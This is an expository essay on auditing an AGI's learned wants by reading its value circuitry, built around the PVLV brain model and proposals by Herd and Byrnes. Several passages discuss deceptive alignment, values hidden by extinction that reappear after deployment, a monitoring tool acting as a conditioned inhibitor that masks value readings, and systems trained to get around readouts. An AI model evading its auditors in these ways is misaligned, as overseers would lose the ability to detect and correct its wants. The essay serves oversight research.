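# Auditing an AGI's learned wants by reading its value circuitry

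## What it would mean to audit an AGI's learned wants

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Such a machine would probably learn much of what it pursues, as animals do, instead of following a list of aims written by a programmer. Its overseers would then need a way to find out what it had come to want. If the machine keeps its estimates of how good things are in a separate part, the overseers could read that part directly.

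The idea comes from neuroscience. Some models of the brain, such as PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value), have modules for learned value that are separate from the parts that perceive, plan and act. The researchers Seth Herd and Steven Byrnes have each proposed using such modules to understand or steer an AGI. No PVLV-style AGI exists, so the evidence comes from animals, computer models of their brains, and artificial systems that are narrower or built differently. Any claim about what an audit would find is therefore conditional on someone building such an AGI.

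A want, as the term is used here, is a learned disposition to steer thought and action towards some outcome. Several other things are easy to mistake for a want.

### Reward, value, error, goal and habit

Take a woman who buys a coffee every morning at a café near her station.

When she drinks the coffee, the reward is the signal that its taste, warmth and caffeine set off in the parts of her brain that learn. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the reward is a single number for each moment and includes no forecast.

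Learned value is the forecast. The café's sign has no taste, but after enough mornings the sight of it predicts coffee. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, defines the value of a situation at time t as a weighted sum of all the rewards that come after it:

V(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a delay reduces a reward's value. If the coffee is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the first sip comes three steps after she sees the sign, then the sign has a value of 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. Since the future is uncertain, the quantity to estimate is an average over the ways the morning might go.

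Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward the woman receives, or newly expects, and the reward she expected before. Dopamine neurons seem to signal it with short bursts and dips in firing. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, these neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, fire less when it is worse, and do not respond when it is fully predicted. If the reward comes late, their firing dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. Her usual coffee, served on time, should therefore produce almost no error as she drinks it, however much she wants it, and an auditor who recorded only this signal at the counter would see a nearly flat line.

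A goal is active when her representation of an outcome is steering her now. She may value coffee highly at midnight without having a goal of getting any. At eight in the morning the goal is active, and we can see this because she looks for another café if the first one is shut.

Habit can bring her to the same counter without any such representation. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which an animal performs with the goal in memory, from habits, which are more automatic, and repetition can turn the first into the second, as *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains. If a doctor tells the woman to give up caffeine and she sincerely stops wanting it, but she still walks into the café on Monday, she is acting from habit. Laboratories use a version of this test called outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the reward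 less desirable and checks whether the subject keeps working for it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that when the devaluation is too weak, researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits.

Pleasure is also distinct from wanting, and the animal evidence for this is strong. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related brain regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they made the normal facial expressions of liking when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. The paper also describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a very low dose of cocaine. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless, but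 they pressed the cocaine button more. People can therefore sincerely deny a want that steers their behaviour, which is one reason for an auditor not to rely on asking an AGI what it wants.

The evidence from coffee is weaker. *Dissociation between wanting and liking for coffee in heavy drinkers* (Koranyi, Brückner and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 heavy drinkers with 32 people who drank little or no coffee, using response-time tests of wanting and liking. On these tests, the heavy drinkers wanted coffee more than the others did but didn't like it more. The groups were small and the measures indirect, and a 2017 study mentioned in Daily Coffee News' *want vs like research applies addiction theory to coffee drinkers* (2020) found no such difference between wanting and liking.

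### Actor and critic

The hope of reading an AGI's wants from one place depends on the actor-critic design, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic scores the results. Barto divides the critic into a fixed part, which assigns primary reward (the kind that evolution wires into an animal), and an adaptive part, which learns to predict how much of that reward is still to come.

The adaptive part exists because consequences come late. The turn out of the station that led to the coffee happened several minutes before the first sip, with many irrelevant events in between. A learner that strengthened only the actions immediately followed by reward would never learn to make the turn. The critic solves this by predicting later reward and using that prediction to provide a reward signal early.

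Here is one step of it, with invented numbers. The woman stands outside the station, a situation that her critic currently values at 2. She turns left and sees the sign, which it values at 8.1. No coffee has arrived, so the reward is 0. The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted new value, minus the old value:

0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 2 ≈ 5.3

The error is positive, so even before the coffee arrives, it makes the actor more likely to turn left next time. It also raises the critic's estimate for the spot outside the station. Over many mornings that estimate climbs to about 7.3, at which point the turn no longer produces an error and the learning stops.

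A critic seems like a good place to read an AGI's wants. The actor's knowledge consists of a vast number of tendencies, each tied to some situation, and nobody could go through them one by one. The critic summarizes them in one or a few numbers on a common scale. It also trained the actor, so whatever the actor learned this way should have left a trace in the critic at some point. And in a system that plans, the critic can score an outcome that the system has only imagined, so an auditor could read the score before the system acts.

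Each of these advantages has a limitation. The number shows how good the critic rates a situation but not why, so a high score at the café door could reflect a love of coffee, of warm rooms or of the man behind the counter. The trace in the critic may fade while the habit it trained persists in the actor. And a critic scores only what the system is perceiving or thinking about at the time, so an auditor looking for a dormant want would first have to get the system to think about the right thing, which requires already having some idea of what to look for.

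Barto also writes that it is misleading to equate the actor with a whole animal. He thinks an animal probably contains many subsystems of this type, only some of which control its movements directly, and that its critic may be one of many. If an AGI resembled the brain in this respect, auditors might have more than one critic to read.

### How an audit differs from watching

We usually learn what someone wants by watching what they do. Behaviour is good evidence, and much of the research on animal wants relies on little else. But different wants can produce the same act. A woman who enters a café might want coffee, the toilet or company, and an observer could tell which only by changing the situation and seeing what she did next.

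Waiting for a powerful AI system to reveal a dangerous want is risky, because the first act to reveal it could be the one that does the damage. A system that understood its position might also behave well for as long as it believed that somebody was checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives this as one of the main arguments for examining a model's internals. It says that safety measures based on behaviour, including deliberate attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving, are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

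An audit should therefore reveal a want before the system acts on it, which is a stricter requirement than explaining an action afterwards. It breaks down into four tests, which are not an established standard but give us a way to compare the cases that follow.

1. Coverage: every want that steers action passes through the part being read. An AGI would fail this test if its value module scored only deliberate plans, while an old habit of deleting error logs ran on without any score at all.
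2. Meaning: the auditor can say what a reading refers to. The audit would fail if the module gave high scores to plans for treating patients and the auditor inferred a concern for health, when the system had learned to seek the praise that followed.
3. Stability: the reading keeps its meaning as the system learns. The audit would fail if a readout fitted in January tracked the value of obeying instructions, and by June further learning had left the same readout tracking how easy the instructions were.
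4. Robustness: the reading stays accurate when training, or the system itself, has reason to change it. The audit would fail if developers penalised high scores for forbidden plans, and the scores fell while the system went on pursuing the plans.

Stability and robustness both concern change, but the remedies differ. If the system changes through ordinary learning, an auditor can refit the readout from time to time. Refitting may not help if the developers are training the system against the readout, because the system would then be trained to get around each new version too.

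### Decoding and intervention

A signal that rises and falls with value may still have no effect on what the AGI chooses. A car's speedometer tracks speed well, but bending its needle does not slow the car. An auditor therefore needs to ask both whether a signal carries information about value and whether it drives choice, and these questions call for different kinds of evidence.

Decoding tests whether information is present in a network. The standard tool is a probe, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes as a simple function trained on a network's internal activity to predict something a person can interpret. The simplest probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activity levels in the network, and the researcher adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output matches the known answers in a set of examples. If the probe then gives the right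 answers on new examples, the network's activity contained the information.

The probe has to be a simple function because a flexible one can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. One check is to train the probe on a control task, with labels that have nothing to do with the network's real job. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a result by Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The accuracies were close, but the code needed to describe the labels with the probe's help was 85 kilobits long for the real task and 470 for the control.

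An auditor of wants also has difficulty getting the known answers. If they come from the system's past choices, the probe may miss the same things that watching behaviour misses. If a critic has an explicit output, the auditor can read the number directly but must still decode which plan or outcome it belongs to.

As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, probing can reveal a correlation between a network's internal activity and some property, but it cannot show whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. This limit applies even when the probe is flawless.

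Researchers can test whether a network uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the network's choice changes. In one method, amnesic probing, the researcher trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the direction in the activity that the probe relied on, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. If the network then behaves differently, the property probably mattered. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises the problem of collateral damage, since a powerful intervention may destroy other information along with its target. Deleting the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the harm that any deletion would do.

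Neuroscientists have encountered both halves of the problem in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes where many studies have found activity that tracks the value of the options on offer. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets, then used light to silence the middle part of the region while the rats were deciding. The exchange rate at which a rat was indifferent between two flavours moved by 0.3%, in an experiment that could have detected a shift of about 10%. The silencing worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on that area. The same group had earlier silenced the outer part of the region, also without any effect on choice.

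Other experiments suggest that the value signals there are not just speedometers, although this evidence alone would suggest they are. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced a nearby area in mice choosing between juices, and the animals' preferences became erratic. In a different rat task, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that choice required activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and in part of the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, passed a very weak current through the region in monkeys while the second of two juices was on offer. The monkeys chose less consistently, although the relative value they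 placed on the juices did not change. The same current did not have this effect during the first offer, when there was nothing yet to compare.

These studies differ in species, task and exact location, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Gardner and colleagues favour the explanation that several overlapping circuits support choice, so the others can still support it when one is silenced. If so, an intervention on a signal may fail to change choices either because the signal plays no part in them or because other signals have the same function. This matters for an auditor because a reading from one value circuit could predict choices well as long as the circuits agreed, but it wouldn't reveal when a different circuit had driven a choice.

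## The PVLV model and what each of its parts would show an auditor

PVLV is a model of how the brain learns to predict reward and how those predictions make dopamine neurons burst or pause. In actor-critic terms, it is a very detailed critic. It was designed to explain conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a light or a tone comes before food or a shock, not for audits. But the model assigns each job to a particular brain region and includes equations for most of those jobs, so we can go through the circuit and ask what an auditor would see at each point.

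PVLV stands for "primary value, learned value". Primary value concerns the reward itself, including how good the food is when it arrives and how much of it the animal expected at that moment. Learned value belongs to the cues that come before a reward, such as the café's sign in the coffee example.

### From the 2007 equations to the 2020 circuit

O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues published the first version in 2007. *PVLV* addresses a weakness in the delta rule, which psychologists also call the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Under this rule, an animal compares the reward it gets with the reward it predicted, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. This explains why dopamine neurons stop responding to a reward once the animal can predict it, but not why they start responding to the cue. When the woman sees the sign, she has no coffee yet, so a rule that predicts only immediate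 reward shouldn't learn to predict reward from the sign.

The usual remedy is temporal-difference learning, which the woman's critic used outside the station. It passes value back along a chain of situations. O'Reilly and colleagues thought the chain would break too easily when the time between cue and reward varies. Yet dogs learn that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even though the owner may first go to the bathroom, turn off the television and check e-mail.

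PVLV therefore keeps the delta rule for primary value and adds a separate system that ties cues directly to rewards. This system learns only when a reward is present or expected. When the leash jingles and no walk has begun, it makes no correction, so it never learns that the leash is worthless. When the walk does begin, it raises the value of any cues still active in the senses or working memory.

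Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning*, argued claim by claim for which brain region carries out each part of the model. They also added a component for novelty, because an unfamiliar stimulus can set off a dopamine burst before the animal has connected it with anything. So when an auditor sees a burst, it may mean only that the stimulus is new.

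The current version of PVLV, described in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy, Herd and colleagues, 2020), is much larger than the earlier ones. It divides the amygdala into two parts, adds a structure called the lateral habenula, and gives punishments their own pathways alongside those for rewards. It also replaces the single quantity of reward in the earlier versions with separate channels for different rewards, such as food and water.

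### Why a familiar reward gives a small signal

The delta rule is short enough to work by hand:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the predicted reward, r is the reward that arrives, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of each error that the animal corrects. Suppose α is 0.2, r is 1, and the animal expects no reward at first. At the first pairing of cue and reward, the error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. At the second pairing, the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16 to 0.36.

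| Pairings so far | Predicted reward V | Error when the next reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Dopamine at the moment of reward follows the right-hand column. An auditor who recorded only that would get a reading of 1 from an animal that had never encountered the cue and 0.11 from one that had been through ten pairings, so she would see very little of a well-established want.

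She could get a stronger signal by withholding the reward. After ten pairings, the error would be 0 − 0.89 = −0.89, a large pause in dopamine firing. But she would have to know which reward to withhold, and each omission would also teach the animal something.

This example simplifies PVLV by using a single V for both the value of the cue and the expectation that cancels the response to the reward. PVLV learns these two values separately, so they can differ. Suppose the learned value system has a learning rate of 0.4 and the primary value system keeps the rate of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). After five pairings, the cue's value is 0.92, while the reward still produces an error of 0.33. Mollick and colleagues need the cue's value to grow faster because the burst at the reward helps to train it, and cancelling the burst early would cut that training short.

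Recordings support the separation. Hazy and colleagues report that dopamine neurons can respond at close to their maximum rate to both cue and reward for hundreds of trials. When the gap between cue and reward is longer than about four seconds, the response to the reward hardly shrinks even after very long training, although the cue now evokes a strong response too. A large burst at the reward could therefore come from an animal that has barely started to learn, or from one that has wanted this reward for months and has to wait for it. This means an auditor cannot measure wanting simply by inverting the right-hand column.

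### The amygdala

The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, and PVLV puts learned value there. The process starts in its basolateral part. The cortex supplies a representation of the current situation, including the cue. When water arrives, it activates the amygdala units that stand for water, and the connections to those units from the cue become stronger. In the 2020 model the change in each connection is

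Δw = ε × x(t−1) × (1 + |δ|) × (y(t) − y(t−1))

where ε is a learning rate, x(t−1) is the cue's activity a moment earlier, δ is the dopamine signal, and y is the activity of the receiving unit, which dopamine also pushes up or down. If the arrival of water takes the unit from 0 to 1, the connection grows a lot. If the cue has already brought the unit to 0.9, the jump is only 0.1 and the connection hardly changes. After training, the cue can activate the water units before any water comes.

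The next stage is the central amygdala, where one group of units collects evidence that a given reward is coming, a second group collects evidence that it isn't, and an output layer subtracts the second from the first. The model adds up the results for all the rewards and sends the total to a nucleus in the brainstem. The nucleus passes on only increases in the total, which make the dopamine neurons burst.

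Of all the parts of the model, the basolateral amygdala would tell an auditor the most. Its activity would show which reward the animal associates with the cue before the reward arrives. This activity stays up for as long as the promising situation continues, whereas the dopamine burst comes only when things improve. An auditor who took readings halfway through the wait for the reward would therefore find the want in the amygdala but nothing unusual in the dopamine.

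The auditor would miss dormant associations in PVLV, as she would in any critic, because they exist only as connection strengths. She could measure those strengths in an artificial system, though hardly in an animal, but she would still have to work out what each connection meant.

The real amygdala is also messier than the simulated one. Neurons with different preferences lie mixed together in the basolateral part, and the larger recent studies that Mollick and colleagues cite describe its learning as complex and distributed. In most of the model's other layers, each kind of reward has its own unit. Mollick and colleagues chose this design partly to make the model's behaviour easier to see and analyse, so some of the neatness that would help an auditor is there for the modellers' convenience. An AGI's designers could also give each kind of reward its own unit, but a system left to learn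 its own code would not necessarily do so.

### The ventral striatum

Primary value depends on the ventral striatum, at the base of the forebrain. Neurons there called patch neurons learn when a particular reward is due and how large it should be. They fire at about that time and directly inhibit the dopamine neurons, so the reward doesn't cause a burst.

The dopamine burst, unopposed at first, trains the patch neurons by strengthening the connections onto them. Stronger patch activity then makes the next burst smaller, until there is almost no burst left to learn from. This loop is a biological form of the delta rule, and it leaves the patch neurons holding the learned value that the dopamine signal no longer shows. In the worked example, after ten pairings, an auditor would read about 0.89 from the patch neurons and 0.11 from dopamine.

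Timing limits the usefulness of that reading. The patch neurons are active around the time a reward is due, so they give much less warning than the amygdala. If the reward comes early, the model resets its clock and the neurons never fire at the usual time, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of interest. They also learn poorly over long delays. In the model, dopamine bursts persist after long waits because the brain's record of elapsed time fades, so the patch neurons cannot learn when to expect the reward. A reading from this region would probably be weakest for wants that will only be satisfied far in the future.

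The model does not include the clock. Mollick and colleagues suppose that it belongs to a goal state in the orbitofrontal cortex, and they supply this input by hand in their simulations.

The ventral striatum also contains matrix neurons, which respond as soon as a cue appears. In the model, a cue for something bad makes dopamine neurons pause by acting through these matrix neurons. The modelers needed this route because they knew of no direct connection from the amygdala to the lateral habenula, which they hold responsible for pauses. An auditor could learn from matrix neurons that a cue matters and whether it predicts something good or bad, but they would add little about how much of the reward the animal expects when it is due.

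### The lateral habenula and the dopamine signal

Neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure near the middle of the brain, fire about 20 to 30 times a second at rest. They fire faster when things turn out worse than expected and slower when they turn out better. Faster firing excites a small relay nucleus, which inhibits the dopamine neurons and makes them pause.

Suppose a trained animal sees its cue but gets no juice. The patch neurons still fire at the usual time for juice and excite the habenula. Juice would normally provide an opposing input that cancels this excitation, as seems to happen in recordings from animals that receive a predicted reward. Without the juice, habenula activity rises and dopamine firing drops. An auditor would see this as a sign that the animal had expected something good.

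The habenula would probably give an auditor a clearer view of disappointment than the dopamine neurons could. Dopamine neurons fire only about five times a second at rest, so their rate cannot fall far. But a missing reward, a painful shock and a cue that predicts a shock all raise habenula activity, so she could not tell from that activity which one had occurred. The habenula is also quiet whenever events go as predicted, so a system that reliably got what it wanted would show almost no activity there.

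Punishment complicates the comparison further. Mollick and colleagues describe an experiment in which a cue always predicted a puff of air to the animal's eye. Even after very extensive training, the dopamine neurons still paused at the puff. The model reproduces this by limiting how far an expectation can cancel a bad outcome. An expected punishment therefore still produces a visible signal when it arrives, while an equally familiar reward produces almost none. An auditor who compared the two signals without accounting for this limit would think the animal cared far more about avoiding air puffs than about getting juice.

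Every part of the circuit feeds into the dopamine signal, so the signal is convenient to record but hard to interpret. About three quarters of recorded dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, whatever the reward is. The size of a dopamine burst also depends on the best reward currently available, so a larger burst in one setting than in another doesn't necessarily mean the animal wants that reward more. Nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a new setting.

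Even the burst at the cue can mislead an auditor, because a recent want can produce a larger burst than an old one. In the 2007 and 2010 versions, an inhibitory component slowly learns to reduce the burst for cues that have long predicted reward. O'Reilly and colleagues included it because an undiminished burst would keep strengthening the same actions indefinitely.

### How a low net value can hide an intact association

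If the experimenter stops giving the reward, the animal gradually stops responding to the cue, which psychologists call extinction. Under the simple delta rule, r is now 0, and ten unrewarded trials lower V from 0.89 to about 0.10, close to where it started.

Extinction does not return real animals to their untrained state. They usually relearn the association faster than they first learned it, and a single free reward can bring the old response back almost in full. The response also tends to return when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, an effect called renewal. For example, an animal that learns in room A and undergoes extinction in room B responds again in room A, and also in a third room it has never seen.

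The 2020 model explains this with new learning that opposes the old. When an expected reward fails to arrive, the dopamine pause strengthens connections to a separate group of units, which then inhibit the units that learned the original association. The original connections stay mostly intact. Neurons of both types seem to exist in the basolateral amygdala, where one group became more active as animals learned to fear a cue and another became more active as the fear was extinguished.

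Countless things fail to happen at any moment, so a model of learning has to explain how a brain could learn from any one of them. In PVLV, the extinction units for a reward learn only when the matching acquisition units are active, so an animal can learn that juice is absent only if it expected juice to some degree.

Renewal occurs in the model because information about the surroundings reaches the extinction units but not the acquisition units. The surroundings in room B strengthen the extinction units' opposition to the acquisition units, and most of that support disappears in any other room. The PVLV paper calls this arrangement an intentional oversimplification but argues that any marked imbalance of the same kind would have a similar effect.

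This could mislead an auditor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the connections from a cue provide 0.90 of evidence for a reward, while the cue and the room together provide 0.85 against it. The net value is 0.05. A system that had never encountered the reward would have a net value of 0, and the auditor could easily mistake the difference for noise. But if the first system moved to a room where the combined evidence against the reward was only 0.20, its net value would rise to 0.70 without any new learning.

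An AGI built on this pattern could behave in the same way after corrective training. Its developers might train it out of some pursuit in their test environment, read a value near zero there, and release it into surroundings that did little to activate the extinction units. The auditor's best defence would be to read the acquisition and extinction units separately, before the model subtracts one from the other. Reading the acquisition units alone might not be enough, because the extinction units partly silence them. High activity in the extinction units would be a better clue to an old association, because they can learn only about a reward that the system once expected. The auditor could then inspect the connections behind it or test the system in several new contexts.

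Conditioned inhibition produces the same kind of concealment from moment to moment. An experimenter teaches an animal that a light means juice, then sometimes plays a tone with the light and gives no juice. The light alone still brings juice. The tone comes to predict that an expected reward will not arrive, and eventually it makes dopamine neurons pause even when played alone. The tone can also suppress the animal's response to a cue it was never paired with, which suggests that it acts on the expectation of juice and not just on the light.

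The light keeps its value throughout, but an auditor who took a reading while the tone was playing would miss most of that value. Playing the tone repeatedly without any consequence does not extinguish its effect. In the model, this is because the tone alone creates almost no prediction error.

For an AGI, an audit could act like the tone. Suppose certain plans had generally led to reward, but never while a monitoring tool was running. Ordinary learning could make the tool a conditioned inhibitor for those plans, so the value module would give them low scores whenever an auditor was reading it. This could happen even if the system didn't understand that it was being checked and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

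### Which reward, as well as how good

Most computer models of reward learning, including standard temporal-difference models, reduce every outcome to one number. If juice and food are equally good, these models represent a cue for one the same way as a cue for the other. The 2020 PVLV model has separate channels for four rewards and four punishments, and its designers could add more. These channels run through both the amygdala and the ventral striatum. Rewards merge into a common value only near the end of the circuit, in the habenula and the dopamine neurons.

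Mollick and colleagues had a scientific reason for using separate channels. If an animal has learned that a light predicts chocolate milk, and the experimenter then adds a tone but still gives chocolate milk, the animal usually learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the milk. But if the experimenter adds the tone and also switches to vanilla milk of equal value, the animal sometimes does learn about the tone. A model that represents value as a single number has difficulty explaining this, because the total value has not changed. In PVLV, the light activates the chocolate channel and the actual drink activates the vanilla channel. Together they send more activity downstream than either would alone, which produces a dopamine burst that lets the animal learn about the tone. The effect does not appear in every experiment, so it is only moderate support for separate channels.

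The channels would help an auditor with the test of meaning. If coffee, warmth and company each had its own channel, she could see which of them caused a high score at the café door. If an AGI had separate channels for patients' recovery and for praise, she could see which one made it rate its treatment plans highly.

The model also predicts that the channels have separate effects on behaviour. In the model, food neurons in the amygdala connect to food neurons in the ventral striatum, and water neurons to water neurons. Silencing the food neurons should therefore make food cues less effective at encouraging actions that earn food, without changing the effect of water cues. Such an experiment would test whether a channel drives action, which a readout alone could not establish.

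However, each channel's label names a basic reward or punishment that the model's builders chose in advance. A channel could show that the system values a plan because it expects praise, but not whose praise it expects or what it thinks it must do to get it. If the system came to want something that had no channel of its own, that want would appear only in the channels for whichever basic rewards had trained it.

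### How well the model fits, and where Byrnes disagrees

The 2020 paper reports twelve simulations. They cover learning from reward, differences between animals that approach the cue and animals that approach the place where food arrives, extinction, rapid relearning, renewal, and rewards that come only some of the time. They also cover conditioned inhibition, learning about a second cue, and learning from punishment, including weak responses to safety. The paper suggests that the model could account for a longer list of effects that were not simulated, including the return of a response after a free reward.

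The matches are mostly qualitative, meaning that the simulated curves rise and fall where the recorded ones do. They differ in a few places. After training in conditioned inhibition, for example, the simulated light picks up some of the inhibition that should belong only to the tone. The authors suggest that a mechanism for attention might correct this. They believe that the anatomy and the data together left them few major choices in the design, though they also call their division of ventral striatal neurons into eight types speculative. The matches are good evidence that a circuit with these parts could produce the known results, but weaker evidence that the brain divides the work this way, because a different circuit might produce them too.

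Steven Byrnes admires the PVLV paper and took several ideas from it, but he thinks parts of the model's anatomy are wrong. In his main example, an animal that is short of salt salivates when it expects some, and an animal that has just had too much may do the same, so the same reaction can predict something good or something bad. In PVLV, the amygdala's signal for an expected reward reaches the dopamine neurons with its positive sign already fixed. Byrnes argues that the sign should depend on the state of the body, so the signal should first pass through the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would work out whether the expected outcome is good at the moment.

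Mollick told Byrnes that information about the body could enter her model through the prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. He replied that he still expected the learning to go wrong. The simulations do not settle the disagreement, because their inputs represent cues, context, timing, rewards and punishments, but not hunger or a shortage of salt.

Byrnes has a related explanation for why the amygdala has no direct connection to the habenula. He expects the signal to go through the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas Mollick and colleagues route it through the ventral striatum. He also thinks that the zones of the amygdala correspond to reactions, such as salivating or flinching, rather than to rewards. He proposes that different dopamine neurons carry different teaching signals at the same time. The 2020 model includes a second group of dopamine neurons that burst at unpleasant events,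 but nothing else in the model uses their output.

If Byrnes is right, an auditor who read only the amygdala would learn that the animal expected salt and was about to salivate, but not whether it wanted any. She would also have to read the state of the body, or find where the brain later combines that state with the amygdala's prediction. An AGI's designers could likewise separate the module that predicts outcomes from the module that judges whether they are currently good. An audit of the first module alone would then fail the test of coverage.

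### The scale of the simulations

A typical trial in the 2020 model lasts five steps of a tenth of a second each. Nothing happens in the first step, the cue comes on in the second, the reward arrives or doesn't in the fourth, and everything turns off in the fifth. The cue is a simple input that needs no interpretation.

Many human wants are much further from any basic reward. Someone who wants to finish a degree may be years and several steps away from its benefits. The 2007 version predicted that conditioning would be weak or absent once a cue was more than two steps from the reward, and O'Reilly and colleagues found only two publications on the question, both consistent with that prediction. The 2020 version changed the rules for learning about cues and simulates the two-step case, but the result is unstable. A cue that predicts another cue but is never followed by the reward first gains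 positive value, then becomes a conditioned inhibitor with further training.

Animals can also revise a value by inference. In one experiment that Mollick and colleagues discuss, monkeys learned that only one of two cues would bring a reward, and that the cues swapped roles from time to time. After one trial revealed a swap, the monkeys' behaviour and dopamine activity both reflected a changed value for the other cue too, although the monkeys had not yet seen that cue since the swap. Mollick and colleagues attribute this kind of inference to the cortex and leave it outside the model.

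An AGI's concepts of a degree, a promise or human welfare would have to come from its world-model, which PVLV takes as given. The AGI's value module might learn to attach value to such concepts the way the simulated amygdala attaches value to a light. The twelve simulations include nothing more abstract than a cue and the place where it appears.

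## Two proposals for reading wants from a value module

Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2020 PVLV paper, thinks a circuit of this kind may also underlie our most abstract preferences. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (RL is reinforcement learning), he suggests that when someone values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers dopamine, much as a light does in a mouse that has learned to expect food after it. "Value" would then mean almost the same thing in people as in reinforcement learning, except that people would base their value estimates on richer concepts.

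If Herd is right, an AGI built like a brain might be easier to oversee than it seems, because its critic would govern most of what it did. Steven Byrnes has a similar proposal, with many narrow predictors instead of one broad critic. Herd considers the two proposals consistent and thinks they differ mostly in terminology.

### Herd's "set value to max" button

Herd imagines a critic that would output a number between 0 and 1 for whatever the system was thinking about. The number would represent the priority the system would give to pursuing that thing as a goal in the current context. An auditor could bring up a topic and read the number.

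Developers could also edit the critic. Herd's procedure assumes an early AGI that has learned a good deal about the world but is still under human control.

1. The developers prompt the system to think about something they would like it to want, such as helping people get what they want.
2. The prompt activates the system's concepts for that topic.
3. The developers press a "set value to max" button, which strengthens all the connections from the active concepts to the critic.

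The critic should then give high scores to plans that involve those concepts and, over time, train new habits to match. Herd thinks this would be much better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the system has learned.

One difficulty is that the button acts on every concept that happens to be active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic multiplies each concept's activity by a weight and adds up the results. While the AGI thinks about helping people, its concept of helping has an activity of 1.0. Its concept of talking to a supervisor has an activity of 0.6, because a supervisor has just given it the prompt. Both weights start at 0.1, and the button raises each one by 0.8 times the concept's activity. Helping ends up with a weight of 0.90, and talking to a supervisor with 0.58. The AGI then compares two plans:

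| Plan | Activity of "helping" | Activity of "talking to a supervisor" | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help many people without any prompting | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Help a little during a long talk with a supervisor | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The AGI chooses the long talk. An auditor who asked it to think about helping people would still get a high score, and she could not learn about the other concept from that score.

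Herd writes that overseers would still have to decode the concepts that feed the critic, or find a way to evoke the right ones. They would also have to decide what they really want the AGI to value, and deal with values and concepts that shift over time, perhaps after the system has left their control. His scheme needs a system that represents its current goals explicitly, which he says systems at the time did not do. He would also let the AGI choose subgoals from everything it has learned. He finds this idea both useful and terrifyingly dangerous, because no clear line separates a subgoal from a final goal. If the critic gave a high score to acquiring more computers, an auditor could not tell from the score whether the AGI wanted them for a task or for their own sake.

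He expects developers would build a powerful critic anyway, because a system can rarely trace a plan all the way to its final reward. A capable system therefore needs some way to judge how promising an intermediate step is. A programmer values finishing one function long before the whole program works, and a chess player judges a position after looking only a few moves ahead.

Herd acknowledges that there is little evidence that one critic does all this in people. The best experiments use animals and short, easy predictions. Brain scans show similar activity when people receive money and social rewards. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond when the animal is about to get advance information about a water reward, even though the information cannot change the reward. This result supports Herd's hypothesis somewhat, because information is more abstract than water. But the information was still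 about water, and Herd says none of these findings directly demonstrates his hypothesis.

Another commenter on the post doubted that such an open-ended critic could work, because if thinking about freedom produced a reward, a person could think about freedom all day. This commenter would tie the critic to basic survival needs, perhaps with built-in social motives as well. Herd answers that the critic can learn to tell imagining from planning. Someone who daydreams about fresh meat all afternoon will be hungry by evening, and the critic should learn from that hunger to give such daydreams less value.

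Herd's answer creates a problem for his own readout. If the critic learns to give low scores to things the system is only imagining, it may also give low scores to things an auditor prompts the system to think about, since the system has no plan to act on them. The auditor would need to get the system to consider the outcome as a real option, which is harder to arrange and possibly less safe.

### The argument about heroin

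The commenter who challenged Herd most strongly gave the example of heroin, which would strongly excite the commenter's reward system but which the commenter does not want. Someone who studied that reward circuitry in isolation from the rest of the brain would conclude that its owner valued heroin. According to the commenter, the information that the owner does not want heroin is in the actor, where a lifetime of learning has put it. If the commenter later became addicted, the new want would be in the actor too.

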